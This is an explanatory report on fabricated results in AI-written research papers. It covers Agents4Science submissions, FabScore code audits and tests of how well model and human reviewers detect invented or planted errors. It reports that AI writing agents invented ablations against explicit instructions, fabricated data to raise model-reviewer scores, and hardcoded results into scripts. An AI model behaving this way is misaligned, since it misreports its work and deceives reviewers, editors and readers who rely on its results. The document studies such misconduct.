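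The team found four kinds of problem. Some citations were irrelevant to the sentences they were attached to. Some descriptions of methods were unclear or wrong. Some interpretations of figures were exaggerated, such as a "dramatic" change that the developers could hardly see. Two of the three papers, those based on LoCoOp and GL-MCM, described additional experiments that were never run, although the writing agent's instructions explicitly forbade this.

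The Min-K%++ paper contains the worst of the wrong descriptions. Its title includes the term "multi-scale", and its method section gives a formula for this part of the method. In the code, the multi-scale part is an option that the experiments did not use. The reported gains therefore appear to come from real runs of a simpler method, much as with the misplaced penalty in the Sakana paper. The ablation table has separate rows for several other parts of the method but none for this one. A careful reader could have noticed the missing row and had reason to ask about it, but it would not have shown that the experiments left the multi-scale part out.

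The invented experiments were all in ablations and side analyses. Miyai and colleagues consider this especially awkward because reviewers look hardest at the main results. The likely reason is that the system starts writing only after its new method has beaten the old one, so the main comparison already exists by then. The writing agent can more easily add a small supporting analysis when the text seems to need one.

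Reviews can lead an AI author to fabricate results. The system puts its drafts through three rounds of revision, partly in response to a model reviewer that sees only the paper. During development, when this reviewer marked the ablations as insufficient, the writing agent often made some up, and the review score then rose. The team tried explicitly banning invented data and also gave the agent well-organised summaries of the real results. The summaries were particularly important, because without enough real material the agent still tended to invent data despite the ban. Agents4Science allowed no replies to reviews, so its reviews could not start this cycle before the decision. At conferences where authors revise or respond, a request for one more experiment could have the same effect if the AI author has no time or means to run it.

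Miyai and colleagues conclude that reviewers have no reliable way to detect an invented ablation, and that a human author would have to check all the result files to rule one out. They infer this from what reviewers can see and did not test reviewers on papers with known inventions. A reviewer in the Sakana experiment did question an invented result, but that paper had given no number for it. An ablation table with plausible values that agree with the text would not give a reviewer that clue. The team recommends reviewing agents that can read the code and result files along with the manuscript.

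Access to code would also help reviewers catch an error that involves no fabrication. When the system worked on GL-MCM, it often wrote methods that adjusted each image's score using the statistics of its batch, the group of images that the program processes together. The test code conventionally puts familiar and unfamiliar images in separate batches, so each batch's statistics reflected the distinction that the detector was supposed to make, and the results improved for an invalid reason. The runs were real, and the reported numbers would have matched the logs. Miyai and colleagues say that a specialist would recognise the mistake immediately, but a specialist with only the manuscript could do so only if the text mentioned the batches.

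### Higher scores for drafts with more inventions

Before choosing the three newer papers, the team had the system write 18, six for each starting point. The team scored them with DeepReviewer, a language model that other researchers had trained to review papers on a scale from 1 to 10. The 18 papers averaged 5.30, and the three chosen papers averaged 5.75. With the same reviewer, papers by The AI Scientist-v2 averaged 2.75 and papers by Zochi averaged 4.50.

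A team member who was very familiar with the original paper read the drafts, results and code, and the team chose on that basis rather than by score. For LoCoOp, the team chose a draft that scored 6 over drafts that scored 6.25 and 6.50, and reported that the higher-scoring drafts contained more invented values and claims.

This observation covers only a few drafts on one topic, the differences in score are slight, and Miyai and colleagues do not say how many fabrications each draft contained. It doesn't establish that fabrication generally raises scores, but it fits what happened during revision, when made-up ablations improved the review. The obvious reason for both is that a model reviewer that sees only the text gives higher scores for complete experiments and clear gains, which are faster to invent than to compute. In this case, a developer who generated many drafts and submitted the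 highest-scoring one would have picked a worse paper than the one the team chose by reading the code.

### The next conference

As of August 2026, the Agents4Science website did not mention a second conference. A separate event, the Conference for AI Scientists (CAISc), has taken up the format. The research group Lossfunk and the Indian university BITS Pilani planned it as a two-day online meeting in July 2026, according to CAISc 2026's *Conference For AI Scientists*. Its organisers name Agents4Science as their inspiration, and CAISc 2026's *AI Across The Scientific Method* lists Federico Bianchi, an Agents4Science organiser, as a speaker.

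The new conference, CAISc 2026, asks for more documentation. Its *Call For Papers* requires three checklists: one on the AI systems and how much autonomy they had, one on where humans intervened, and one on responsibility and reproducibility, which includes the information others need to replicate the research. It also promises a final review by human experts in both tracks.

One track is for problems whose solutions a program can check, such as packing shapes into a small space. Authors must submit the solution in a form that software can verify, along with the manuscript, so reviewers don't have to trust the authors' account of how they found it. The other track takes ordinary research papers, including experimental ones. The call asks these authors to document "related AI use artifacts", which might include logs, but it doesn't explicitly require code or the output of every run. For an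 experimental result, reviewers may again have little more than the manuscript and the authors' checklist answers.

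## Audits of the code behind Agents4Science papers

Because Agents4Science published its submissions and reviews, outsiders can compare the reviews with what the authors' code does. Chen and colleagues did this for 54 of the papers using FabScore, the tool that found the random-number script behind submission 220. They also ran it on 90 papers by three fully automated research systems, for a total of 144.

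### How FabScore works

FabScore uses a coding agent, a language model that can open files and run commands, to examine a paper and its code in four stages.

FabScore's agent first lists the claims to check: the numbers in the tables, the figures, and any numerical results in the text of the results section that aren't already in the tables. It skips settings, such as the number of training passes, and statements without a number. FabScore therefore misses invented results that a paper reports only in words, such as the temperature-scaling claim in the Sakana experiment.

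The agent then reads the code, logs and saved outputs without running anything. It can settle some claims at this point, for instance if the paper names one dataset and the code loads another, or if a stored results file contains the reported number. To confirm a figure, the agent has to find the underlying data, not just a finished image in the repository.

The agent runs code when reading doesn't settle a claim and the repository seems able to test it. It checks one claim at a time, reuses existing outputs where they fit, and otherwise runs the smallest useful command. If a file is missing, the agent must try to regenerate it with the paper's own code before deciding anything.

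Finally, each claim gets one of six verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | The code, stored outputs or a new run support the claim |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the data in the paper |
| Experiment fabrication | The code carries out a different procedure from the one in the paper |
| Result fabrication | Data and procedure match, but the logs or a new run give a different number |
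| No code files | The repository has nothing relevant to the claim |
| Insufficient evidence | The repository has something relevant, but not enough to decide |

Chen and colleagues count "no code files" and "insufficient evidence" as unverifiable. The agent is instructed not to return a verdict of fabrication merely because code or outputs are missing.

When a claim has several faults, FabScore labels it by the earliest one, in the order data, experiment, result. For example, submission 307, a rejected paper on finding anomalies in changing networks, reports gains of 15–30% over rival methods on real datasets, but its repository contains no such comparison. The code hardcodes the scores of the paper's own method, with a comment about creating synthetic data for demonstration. Hardcoded scores would fit experiment fabrication, the label that submission 220 received, but this claim counts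 as data fabrication because mock data comes earlier in the order.

The order keeps the labels consistent, but it also makes the split between types partly a convention, because a wrong number never counts as result fabrication if its data or procedure was wrong too. In one clear case of result fabrication, a paper from FARS, one of the automated systems, reports a difference of about 10 percentage points where its own results file records 2.2.

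### How far to trust the verdicts

Six people with AI research experience checked every fabrication that FabScore flagged in 30 papers, ten of them from Agents4Science. Two experts judged each detection separately and then agreed on a verdict. When FabScore used Claude Code as its agent, the experts confirmed 142 of 144 detections, a precision of 98.6%. They also agreed with the type of fabrication assigned in 119 of the 142. In 18 of the 23 wrong labels, Claude Code had labeled a problem with the experiment as a result fabrication, apparently because it noticed a conflict between the paper and a log and did not examine the code further.

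The 98.6% is probably a little high, because the experts saw FabScore's verdict and explanation next to each claim, and it is easier to agree with an explanation than to reach the same view alone. Detections from the same script also tend to be all correct or all wrong, so the 144 detections amount to fewer than 144 independent tests. Still, with OpenAI's Codex as the agent, the experts rejected 67 of 337 detections, 58 of them for insufficient evidence.

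Chen and colleagues did not measure how many fabrications FabScore misses, since someone would have had to search all the code for every discrepancy. But on the same 30 papers, the experts confirmed 270 of Codex's detections and 142 of Claude Code's. If the two agents worked from similar lists of claims, Claude Code missed at least 128 real cases and found at most 53% of them. (These two figures are calculated from the published counts. Chen and colleagues do not report them.) They still chose Claude Code for the full audit because they considered precision critical. That is reasonable for a tool that accuses authors, but a paper without detections may still contain fabrications.

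### What FabScore found at the conference

The audit covered all 27 accepted papers with available code, plus 27 rejected papers with code that Chen and colleagues sampled to match.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Papers audited | 27 | 27 |
| Papers with at least one fabrication | 16 (59.3%) | 22 (81.5%) |
| Claims checked | 2,438 | 1,387 |
| Verified claims | 19.8% | 30.0% |
| Unverifiable claims | 68.5% | 16.5% |
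| Fabricated claims | 11.7% | 53.6% |

Chen and colleagues read the difference between 59.3% and 81.5% as a negative correlation between fabrication and acceptance. The paper counts alone are thin support for this. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance would produce a split at least this uneven if acceptance and fabrication were unrelated. Applied to 16 and 22 out of 27, it gives a p-value of about 0.14, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. (This, too, is a calculation from the published counts.)

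The gap between accepted and rejected papers is much larger at the claim level, but a good part of it arises because accepted papers' repositories contain less evidence for FabScore to check claims against. More than two thirds of the numbers in accepted papers were unverifiable. Among the claims that FabScore could decide, 37% were fabricated in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones. Repositories can support far more checking, since FabScore verified 97.9% of claims in the 30 FARS papers.

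How often did a paper with a fabricated result pass? A rough estimate assumes that the sampled rates hold for all 48 accepted and 205 rejected papers:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a fabrication | 48 × 16/27 = 28.4 | 205 × 22/27 = 167.0 | about 15% |
| Without one | 48 × 11/27 = 19.6 | 205 × 5/27 = 38.0 | about 34% |

On these figures, papers with a fabrication were a bit less than half as likely to be accepted as papers without one. This doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers noticed the fabrications, because an AI system that fails to implement an experiment may also write a worse paper.

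This is a rough guide because some papers have no code. FabScore checked every accepted paper that had code, which left 21 unchecked. Depending on how many of those 21 contain fabricated results, the total for accepted papers is between 16 of 48 (33%) and 37 of 48 (77%). If the estimate for rejected papers is held fixed, reviewers accepted between 9% and 18% of the papers with fabricated results. It is hard to guess where in that range the true share falls, because some papers without code may be theoretical and have no experiments to fabricate, while others may lack code because nobody ran any experiments.

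The findings on rejected papers are even less certain, because the audit uses a sample of 27 to represent 205 papers, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many rejected papers had code.

### What the model reviews questioned

FabScore found 1,027 fabricated claims in the 38 affected papers. Chen and colleagues then had a language model check, for each claim, whether any of the conference's model-written reviews had both mentioned and criticised it. The reviews had done so for 142 claims (13.8%).

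| Type | Fabricated claims | Questioned in a model review | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 27 | 14 | 51.9% |
| Experiment | 883 | 90 | 10.2% |
| Result | 117 | 38 | 32.5% |
| All | 1,027 | 142 | 13.8% |

(The counts for the three types follow from the published percentages.)

The low figure for experiments is unsurprising if reviewers see only the manuscript. When a script replaces an experiment with constants, the paper can still describe the experiment consistently and contain no sign of the fabrication. Fabricated results more often leave evidence in the paper, perhaps because the true number still appears in another table or figure. The 51.9% for data is based on only 27 claims, so one thorough review of one bad paper could have changed it a lot.

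About 72% of the fabricated claims (743, or 53.6% of 1,387) come from rejected papers, so the 13.8% coverage mainly reflects reviews of those papers. Chen and colleagues do not report coverage separately for accepted papers, the figure that matters most for whether fabrications get through review.

Counting by claim also makes the reviewers look worse than counting by paper would. One bad script can invalidate a table of 60 numbers, and a reviewer who questions two of them gets credit for two out of 60, although one such objection would be enough for an editor to ask for logs. Chen and colleagues found 49 reviews that questioned at least one fabricated claim. Each paper had three model reviews, so the reviewers raised a relevant doubt about at least 17 of the 38 affected papers, or 45%.

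A review counted as a catch only if it referred to the specific claim, so the reviewer who doubted all the experiments in the LoCoOp paper because an AI had written it would not have been credited with one. Chen and colleagues do not report having a human check the language model's decisions.

A bigger gap in the comparison is that Chen and colleagues applied this test only to fabricated claims, so nobody knows how often the same reviews criticised numbers that FabScore had verified. If the model reviewers questioned 14% of those as well, their complaints would be useless for telling invented numbers from real ones.

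Of the 49 reviews that caught a problem, 31 (63.3%) pointed to a contradiction inside the paper, 16 objected to impossible arithmetic or a lack of numerical evidence, and only two (4.1%) noted a mismatch between text and code. Those two reviewers may not have opened the repository, because the category covers any code snippet the reviewer had, and papers sometimes include code.

### What the human experts questioned

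If the organisers followed their procedure, a human expert read each of the 16 accepted papers in which FabScore later found fabrications. The published comparison covers only the model reviews, so it is unknown how many of those experts questioned a fabricated number.

A few human comments on accepted papers have appeared elsewhere. Bianchi and colleagues quote an economics professor who wrote of a paper on simulated job markets that "the results are well supported". The human reviewer of the paper discussed in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* said it showed "a clear and reproducible failure mode". Neither paper is known to be among the 16. Both comments may well be right, but they were apparently based only on the manuscripts.

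The acceptance figures also provide little evidence about human judgment, because 174 of the 205 rejected papers fell below the model reviewers' cutoff and never reached a human. If the 27 sampled rejections are typical, only about four of them had a human reader. The difference between 16 and 22 affected papers therefore mostly reflects how the models scored the papers.

The human reviews of the 16 papers are public, so someone could count how many flagged fabricated results. *FARS* (2026) describes a study with the right design, but for a different set of papers. Human experts reviewed the output of the FARS system, and the source files were also audited. The stated reason for this design is that current automated reviewers are not built to detect unverifiable results or methods that differ from their implementation.

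### The organisers' own audits

Agents4Science also had Claude Code audit the code behind its submissions, and its submissions page offers the results of these "agentic audits" where available. Claude Code looked for missing or unfinished parts, hardcoded results, cherry-picked seeds, differences between code and paper, and software that others could not obtain. In some reports it also noted whether the authors had logged the prompts they gave their AI systems. It graded each submission's overall risk, for example as medium, high or critical. In the report on submission 197, it also checked some individual claims against the code but, unlike FabScore, did not give a verdict on every reported number. The reports on submissions 197, 213, 284 and 295 describe Claude Code reading files but not running the experiments.

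The audit method worked best on submission 295, a paper about discovering catalysts. The paper reports that 82% of its candidate materials met a stability criterion, meaning their energy was within 0.05 electronvolts per atom of the most stable alternative. Such energies normally come from density functional theory (DFT), a demanding quantum-mechanical calculation. Agents4Science graded the code critical because it contains no working DFT calculation, only random numbers under the comment "Mock DFT results for demonstration".

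Those random numbers could not have produced the 82% either. One function draws the energy evenly between 0 and 0.2 eV, which puts 25% of candidates within the limit. Another draws between −0.05 and 0.15 eV and sets negative values to zero, which puts 50% within it. With the more than 250 candidates the paper claims, either rate would practically never yield 82% by chance. The script in submission 220 did generate the number in the table, but here the number came from outside the uploaded code. The audit does not establish whether it came from other code, a manual calculation or nothing at all, and it includes a request to the authors for the program they used.

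Submission 284 presents a system, described in *BadScientist* by Jiang, Feng and colleagues, that writes convincing papers without running any experiments, to test whether model reviewers accept them. It also got a bad grade, but for a quite different reason. Agents4Science graded it high risk, mainly because the upload contained no results. A file in the results folder linked to an anonymous site that was supposed to hold them.

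Nothing in that audit suggests that the results were fabricated. Claude Code found that the program was complete, had no hardcoded results, and used the settings described in the paper. It also judged that the external results had likely come from this code. But it lacked the outputs and the scripts that turned them into the paper's percentages. FabScore's rules would probably classify these claims as unverifiable, which is correct. A reader who took "high risk" to mean "probably fabricated" would have accused the researchers of fabrication only because a link had not been opened.

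The same audit also wrongly reports, as a critical finding, that the models named in the code, including GPT-5 and o3, do not exist. They existed by then, and GPT-5 was one of the conference's three reviewers. Claude Code was evidently relying on its training data, since its October report described OpenAI's models "as of January 2025".

The grades are inconsistent as well. Submission 197 also lacked its outputs and depended on paid access to a company's models. Agents4Science listed one critical and two high-severity issues for it, but its overall grade was medium. A count of high-risk grades would therefore be a poor measure of how many papers contain invented results.

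The audits seem to have had no effect on acceptance. The reports on submissions 284 and 295 are dated 14 October 2025, which was nine days after the decisions and eight days before the event, according to the conference's timetable. Bianchi and colleagues, who ran the conference, don't mention a code audit in their account of the decisions and the additional checks.

However, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes the project's accepted paper as a borderline case that passed "correctness checks and a code audit". That audit could have taken place after the decision, or in an earlier round that the organisers did not describe. If there was an earlier round, it can't have had much effect on acceptances, since the organisers accepted submission 220 with a success rate typed into its evaluation script.

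### Bugs, broken uploads and inventions

"Fabrication" is arguably too strong a word for what FabScore measures. Chen and colleagues define experiment fabrication broadly enough to include a wrong statistical formula, a script that crashes because of a basic defect, and an output folder that mixes up different runs. Human researchers make all of these mistakes, and few people would call them fraud.

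The objection has some force, and the published breakdown of causes allows a rough test of how much. Across all 144 papers, FabScore flagged 1,479 claims, about 69% of them from Agents4Science. Chen and colleagues had a language model sort these by cause. In about 520 cases, simulated or hardcoded values stood in for part of the experiment. In about 60, the code used mock data instead of the real data in the paper, and in about 180 the paper's number conflicted with the stored logs. Together these make up roughly half of all the flagged claims, and in most of them the number is not a measurement of what the paper says it measured. (A conflict with a log can also be a real number with the wrong label, which misleads the reader just as much.)

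Wrong formulas and software bugs account for about 22%. These are ordinary errors, in which an experiment may have taken place but a mistake in it made the reported number wrong. The remaining quarter or so is harder to classify and is mostly code that skips a step the paper describes or runs steps in a different order, as the Sakana system did when it penalised the wrong part of its network.

A repository can also mislead because it isn't the one the authors used. Some may have uploaded a demonstration version, or tidied their files at the last minute and broken them. FabScore's rule that missing code is never proof of fabrication protects authors who upload too little, but not those who upload the wrong version, because that version visibly contradicts the paper.

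Submission 213, the paper on office buildings, shows how hard it can be to tell a bug from something worse. Agents4Science graded it high risk but called it a legitimate research effort with a serious bug. To evaluate the trained network, the script skips the two hidden layers and applies the last layer directly to the input. Claude Code concluded that the script would give wrong values. But by the audit's own figures, the last layer takes 64 numbers and the input has 14, so the program would stop with an error before producing any values. According to a note in the results folder, training did not run in that environment because a software library was missing.

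So the evaluation results in that paper came either from a different version of the code or from no run at all, and it is impossible to tell which from the files. Running the script would have exposed the error immediately. An auditor that only read the code concluded that the program runs but gives the wrong answer, which is a much more innocent explanation.

Chen and colleagues break down causes by claim, not by paper, and a paper counts if even one of its numbers qualifies. It is therefore unknown how many of the 16 accepted papers would still count under a narrower definition. If half of the affected papers in both the accepted and rejected groups dropped out, papers with a fabrication would still have passed review about 15% of the time. But the estimated number of accepted papers with a fabricated result would fall from about 28 of 48 to about 14.

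## Tests in which reviewers read papers with known inventions or errors

In a controlled test, the experimenters know in advance what is false, so they can measure both the inventions that reviewers miss and the false alarms, when reviewers question sound numbers. Chen and colleagues did not measure false alarms in the model reviews at Agents4Science.

Some experimenters mix real papers with papers whose results are all invented, and check whether reviewers can tell them apart. Others plant an error in a real paper, for instance by changing a number or reversing a conclusion. A reviewer who is good at finding planted errors may still miss invented results, because a planted error usually conflicts with something else in the paper, while invented results may all agree with each other.

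### Real papers mixed with invented ones

Jiang and colleagues tested detection on 50 real submissions to ICLR 2025 and 50 invented papers from their BadScientist system. Three OpenAI models read the manuscripts without code or data. In one version of the test, each model wrote a normal review and also had to label the paper as supported or at risk of fabrication, quoting lines as evidence. In the other, it gave only the label and the evidence.

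| Model | Task | Invented papers flagged | Real papers flagged | Correct flags if one paper in five were invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Review and check | 81.6% | 44.9% | 31% |
| o3 | Check only | 98.0% | 84.0% | 23% |
| o4-mini | Review and check | 0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | Check only | 64.0% | 74.0% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 | Review and check | 0% | 0% | no flags |
| GPT-4.1 | Check only | 24.0% | 12.0% | 33% |

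(The last column is a calculation from the published rates.)

If o3 reviewed and checked 100 submissions, 20 of them invented, it would flag about 16 of the invented papers and 36 of the 80 real ones. Only 31% of its 52 flags would be correct. In the test, where half the papers were invented, about 65% of its flags were correct.

Still, o3 was 1.8 times as likely to flag an invented paper as a real one, and only about four of the 48 papers it would leave unflagged would be invented. An editor could use o3 to decide which papers to examine first, but would have to examine half of all submissions and could not treat a flag as grounds for an accusation.

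The other two models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, flagged no invented papers when they also had to write a review. When they only had to do the check, o4-mini flagged more real papers than invented ones. GPT-4.1 flagged 12 invented papers and six real ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The test probably makes detection look easier than it would be at a conference for AI-authored papers. All the invented papers came from an AI system, while the real ones were ordinary conference submissions, presumably written mostly by people. A model could have scored well just by recognising AI prose, and the test included no AI-authored papers with real results, which would have shown whether this happened. It is also unclear exactly what the model was asked. Jiang and colleagues write in the paper that the check targets invented evidence and unsupported claims, not AI-assisted writing, but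 on their project page they describe it as detecting AI-generated content.

However, some of o3's apparent false alarms may have been correct, because nobody compared the 50 real submissions with their code to rule out fabricated results.

### Doubts that did not change the decision

In a larger experiment, the same three models reviewed six sets of about 100 invented papers each. The team used 200 real ICLR submissions to set two acceptance thresholds, and a paper counted as accepted if its average score reached the threshold being used. Under the stricter threshold, the models accepted real papers at about the same rate as the conference did, roughly 32%. They accepted between 32% and 82% of the invented papers, depending on the set and the threshold.

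The highest acceptance rate is 18% in the ACL proceedings abstract, according to the listing for Jiang and colleagues, but 82.0% in the preprint's abstract and results table. No rate in that table is below 32%. The 18% could be the share of papers rejected in the same set (100 − 82), given by mistake, or it could come from a revised analysis. The proceedings abstract doesn't explain the change, and the discrepancy remains unresolved, but 82.0% is the figure supported by published results.

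Many reviews flagged integrity concerns but still gave an accepting score. In each of the six sets, o3 accepted between 26% and 52% of the papers it had flagged, and about a third overall. o4-mini accepted about four in five, but it had flagged fewer than 30 papers in total. Jiang and colleagues do not report how often each model accepted papers it had not flagged. If o3 accepted two thirds of its unflagged papers, then its concerns did lower its scores, but not enough to reject every flagged paper.

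Only the average of the three scores counted, as in the first stage of Agents4Science. A written warning therefore had no effect unless the model that wrote it also lowered its score, and even then higher scores from the other two models could offset the lower one.

Adding the explicit check to the review increased both integrity concerns and acceptances. The share of papers that drew an integrity concern from at least one model rose from 57.3% to 86.0%, and the share that met the stricter acceptance threshold rose from 28% to 44%. The published table doesn't show whether the check helped invented papers get through. One of its entries is 37.0%, which would be 18.5 papers out of 50, so the table must cover all 100 papers, half of them real. The 16 additional acceptances could be mostly real papers or mostly invented ones.

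The 86.0% also means that at least 36 of the 50 real papers drew a concern. Concerns that common hardly distinguish an invented paper from a real one, so an editor would have some reason to ignore them.

Jiang and colleagues recommend that no paper with an integrity flag be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. This would stop reviewers from flagging a paper and accepting it anyway, but it would create a lot of work at o3's error rates. If one submission in five were invented, senior reviewers would have to check 52 of every 100 papers, and 36 of those 52 would be real.

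### Faulty logic in real papers

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether model reviewers detect when a paper's evidence doesn't support its claims. They had a language model break the reasoning in 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing. Some edits presented a correlation as a cause or removed a condition from a finding. Others weakened a result so that it no longer supported the conclusion, for example by changing a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807.

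The edits to conclusions came closest to fabrication, because they added a result that no experiment in the paper had produced. One paper reported a 5% gain in accuracy on a set of maths problems, and the edited version also claimed "an even greater improvement of 7%".

A model's review can change after any edit, even one that only affects spelling. Dycke and Gurevych therefore made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling or a different layout, to compare with the 391 versions with faulty logic. They measured how many comments concerned soundness, how positive the review was, and what score it gave. For all 12 reviewers tested, faulty logic had no significantly greater effect than harmless edits on any of these measures. The 12 included DeepReviewer, the model that had scored the drafts by Jr. AI Scientist.

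To check that their test could detect a reaction, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score. The test clearly detected the difference. However, a reviewer that caught one flaw in ten would have changed the averages much less, and the test might have missed it. The reviews barely changed on average, but the reviewers may still have caught an occasional flaw.

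*ProReviewer* (2026) directly measured how often reviewers caught planted errors, using 115 edited papers from the same collection. Three review systems built on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, listed the planted error among the paper's weaknesses in 15% to 21% of cases. The ProReviewer model, which is much smaller and designed to investigate a paper before reviewing it, did so in 27%. In some of the remaining cases, it identified the error in its working log but left it out of the final review.

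Some of the misses might be due to faulty edits that gave reviewers little to find. Three language researchers checked a sample and judged that about 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness.

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) took more care to ensure that every error could be found. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to ICLR 2026 and left the contradicting evidence in place. For instance, if the abstract claimed a speed-up of 2.5 times, the results section still gave the original 2.25. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when told to check numbers and figures against each other.

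With only the text, Pixtral caught 36% of the contradictory numbers and Qwen caught 1%. Neither model ever detected a reversed trend, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures included invented descriptions of them. Both models gave an average score of at least 7 out of 10 to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected and scored at 3.4.

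### What newer models find in the manuscript

Newer models find far more planted errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted false claims, faulty reasoning, flawed experiments and altered formulas in papers from eight fields, and ran the strongest models on 24 of those papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. All three studies tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

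| Test | GPT-5.5 in a simple setting | Best single system |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, eight fields | 59.8% | 71.6% (GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview) |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 60.5% | 70.6% (Skepthical) |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 63.9% | 81.1% (GPT-5.5 with long instructions) |
| Litvak, psychology | 66% | 71% (GPT-5.5 with more reasoning) |

OpenAIReview goes through a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary to detect when a later passage conflicts with an earlier one. Skepthical, built by Zubeldia and colleagues, combines several models with programs that recalculate the paper's numbers and look up its citations. None of these systems had the authors' code or data.

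GPT-5.5 found around 60% of the errors in three collections with a simple prompt, so newer models clearly can do better from the manuscript alone. It is uncertain how much better, because nobody tested the older models on the same errors. The choice of model and instructions also matters at least as much as the release date. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 11% of the errors in the machine-learning papers with a one-sentence prompt, no better than Alharbi's older models, but it found 51% when given a long list of checks to carry out.

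Instructions also determined whether a model used its tools. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code astrophysics papers to review and a Python program for calculations. When told only to write a referee report, it ran no code. With detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts and detected 91% of numerical errors, up from 42%. The scripts could check whether a paper's numbers were consistent but couldn't show whether anyone had measured them.

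Training a model on human reviews helped very little. OpenReviewer-8B, which was trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found less than 2% of the errors in either field. This may be partly because the model is small.

These tests provide much less information about false alarms. Litvak did not measure them, and neither did Nguyen and colleagues in their planted-error test. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 in its simpler setting made 704 comments on ten papers and caught 66 planted errors. The other comments may well have been correct, since the original papers had flaws too, but an editor would have to read about 70 comments per paper to find out. When Nguyen and colleagues offered OpenAIReview to the public, users voted down 283 comments, and a language model classified 109 of those as false positives.

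Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their reviewers on clean copies of the papers. For most systems, less than 10% of the complaints were clearly false, though complaints about mathematics were wrong much more often. This is a share of complaints, so it can't be compared with the 44.9% of real papers that o3 suspected. Skepthical made 106 complaints about the 15 clean astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper, and only 2.8% of them were clearly false. Ordinary papers evidently contain plenty to object to, so a long list of justified complaints doesn't indicate that a paper's results are invented.

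Combining models helps because they miss different errors. In Litvak's test, all the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they all missed were omissions, in which Litvak had deleted something the reader needed. One paper lost its statement that the authors had reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. Because a missing statement doesn't contradict anything in the paper, a reviewer has to know what should be there to notice the omission.

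Planted errors can also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people judged 50 contradictions that a language model had written into papers and found that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences. A reviewer could notice the mismatch without understanding the science, although the review systems in that test still did poorly.

### Human reviewers

Medical journals used planted errors to test human reviewers long before language models could write reviews. Godlee et al. and Baxt et al. published such trials in 1998, and Schroter et al. published another in 2008, conducted at the British journal *BMJ*.

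The *BMJ* trial used three reports of randomised trials, each altered to contain nine major and five minor errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, more than 600 reviewers took part, and between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each report. On average they found 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about a third at best. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* gives an average of 2.6 for the 607 reviewers.

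GPT-5.5 found twice that share in its tests, but this doesn't show that it is twice as good a reviewer, because the errors were different and the *BMJ* figure covers only major ones. Human reviewers may also stop early, since two fatal flaws in a trial are enough to recommend rejection and there is little reason to list the other seven. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, told GPT-5.5 to return every issue it found, although Zubeldia and colleagues' simple prompt asked only for a referee report. When Nguyen and colleagues compared human and AI comments on 70 conference papers, humans had written 80% of the comments about novelty and other features of the paper as a whole, while the AI systems had written most of those about technical details.

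Training does not seem to help human reviewers much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports. The training included workshops, a self-taught course, mentoring and feedback from editors. The results varied widely between trials, so a modest benefit is possible. The trials also rated the reports as a whole, so the ratings might not reflect an improvement in spotting errors. In the one trial that recorded time, reviewers spent about two hours on a manuscript with or without training, which leaves little time to check every number.

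None of these studies tested whether people can recognise invented data in an AI-written paper. A small study of results tables in *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) came closer. Three doctoral students in computer science saw 50 tables in random order, 25 from real papers on natural language processing and 25 with invented numbers from AI-generated papers. Their judgments gave an AUROC of 0.66, which means that if they compared a random invented table with a random real one, they would rate the invented table as more likely to be invented about 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

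Three students are too few for a precise estimate, and they saw the tables without the text around them. A reviewer with the whole paper might catch an invented table by comparing it with the description of the experiment. But the text could also make the table more convincing by explaining every number in it.

Huang and colleagues also built a program that did much better than the students. It checks tables for numbers that look unusual given their headings and row labels, and for features such as repetition and rounding. It reached an AUROC of 0.987 on papers from the AI model used to develop it, and 0.883 on papers from a newer one. As in the BadScientist test, though, every invented table came from an AI-written paper and every real table from a human-authored one. The program may have partly learned to recognise AI authorship, in which case it would also flag AI-authored papers whose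 numbers came from real runs.

### Invented numbers that agree with each other

Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 70% for the old method and 75% for the new one, and the abstract gives the gain as five points. If an experimenter changes the gain in the abstract to nine points, a reviewer can find the error by subtraction. If an AI system invented the 70% and the 75% and then calculated the gain from them, the figures will agree, and a reviewer won't find the invention by comparing one part of the paper with another.

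The main table of submission 220 was consistent in this way, and most of the Agents4Science reviews that caught a fabricated claim had found a contradiction.

Researchers who plant errors in papers deliberately leave out invented numbers that fit the rest of the paper. Alharbi kept evidence contradicting each error in the manuscript so that reviewers had a fair chance of catching it. Nguyen and colleagues discarded altered values that the rest of the paper never used, because nobody could tell them from typing errors. Both choices are sensible for measuring how carefully a reviewer reads, but they mean that a detection rate of 60% or 70% applies only to errors selected for being detectable.

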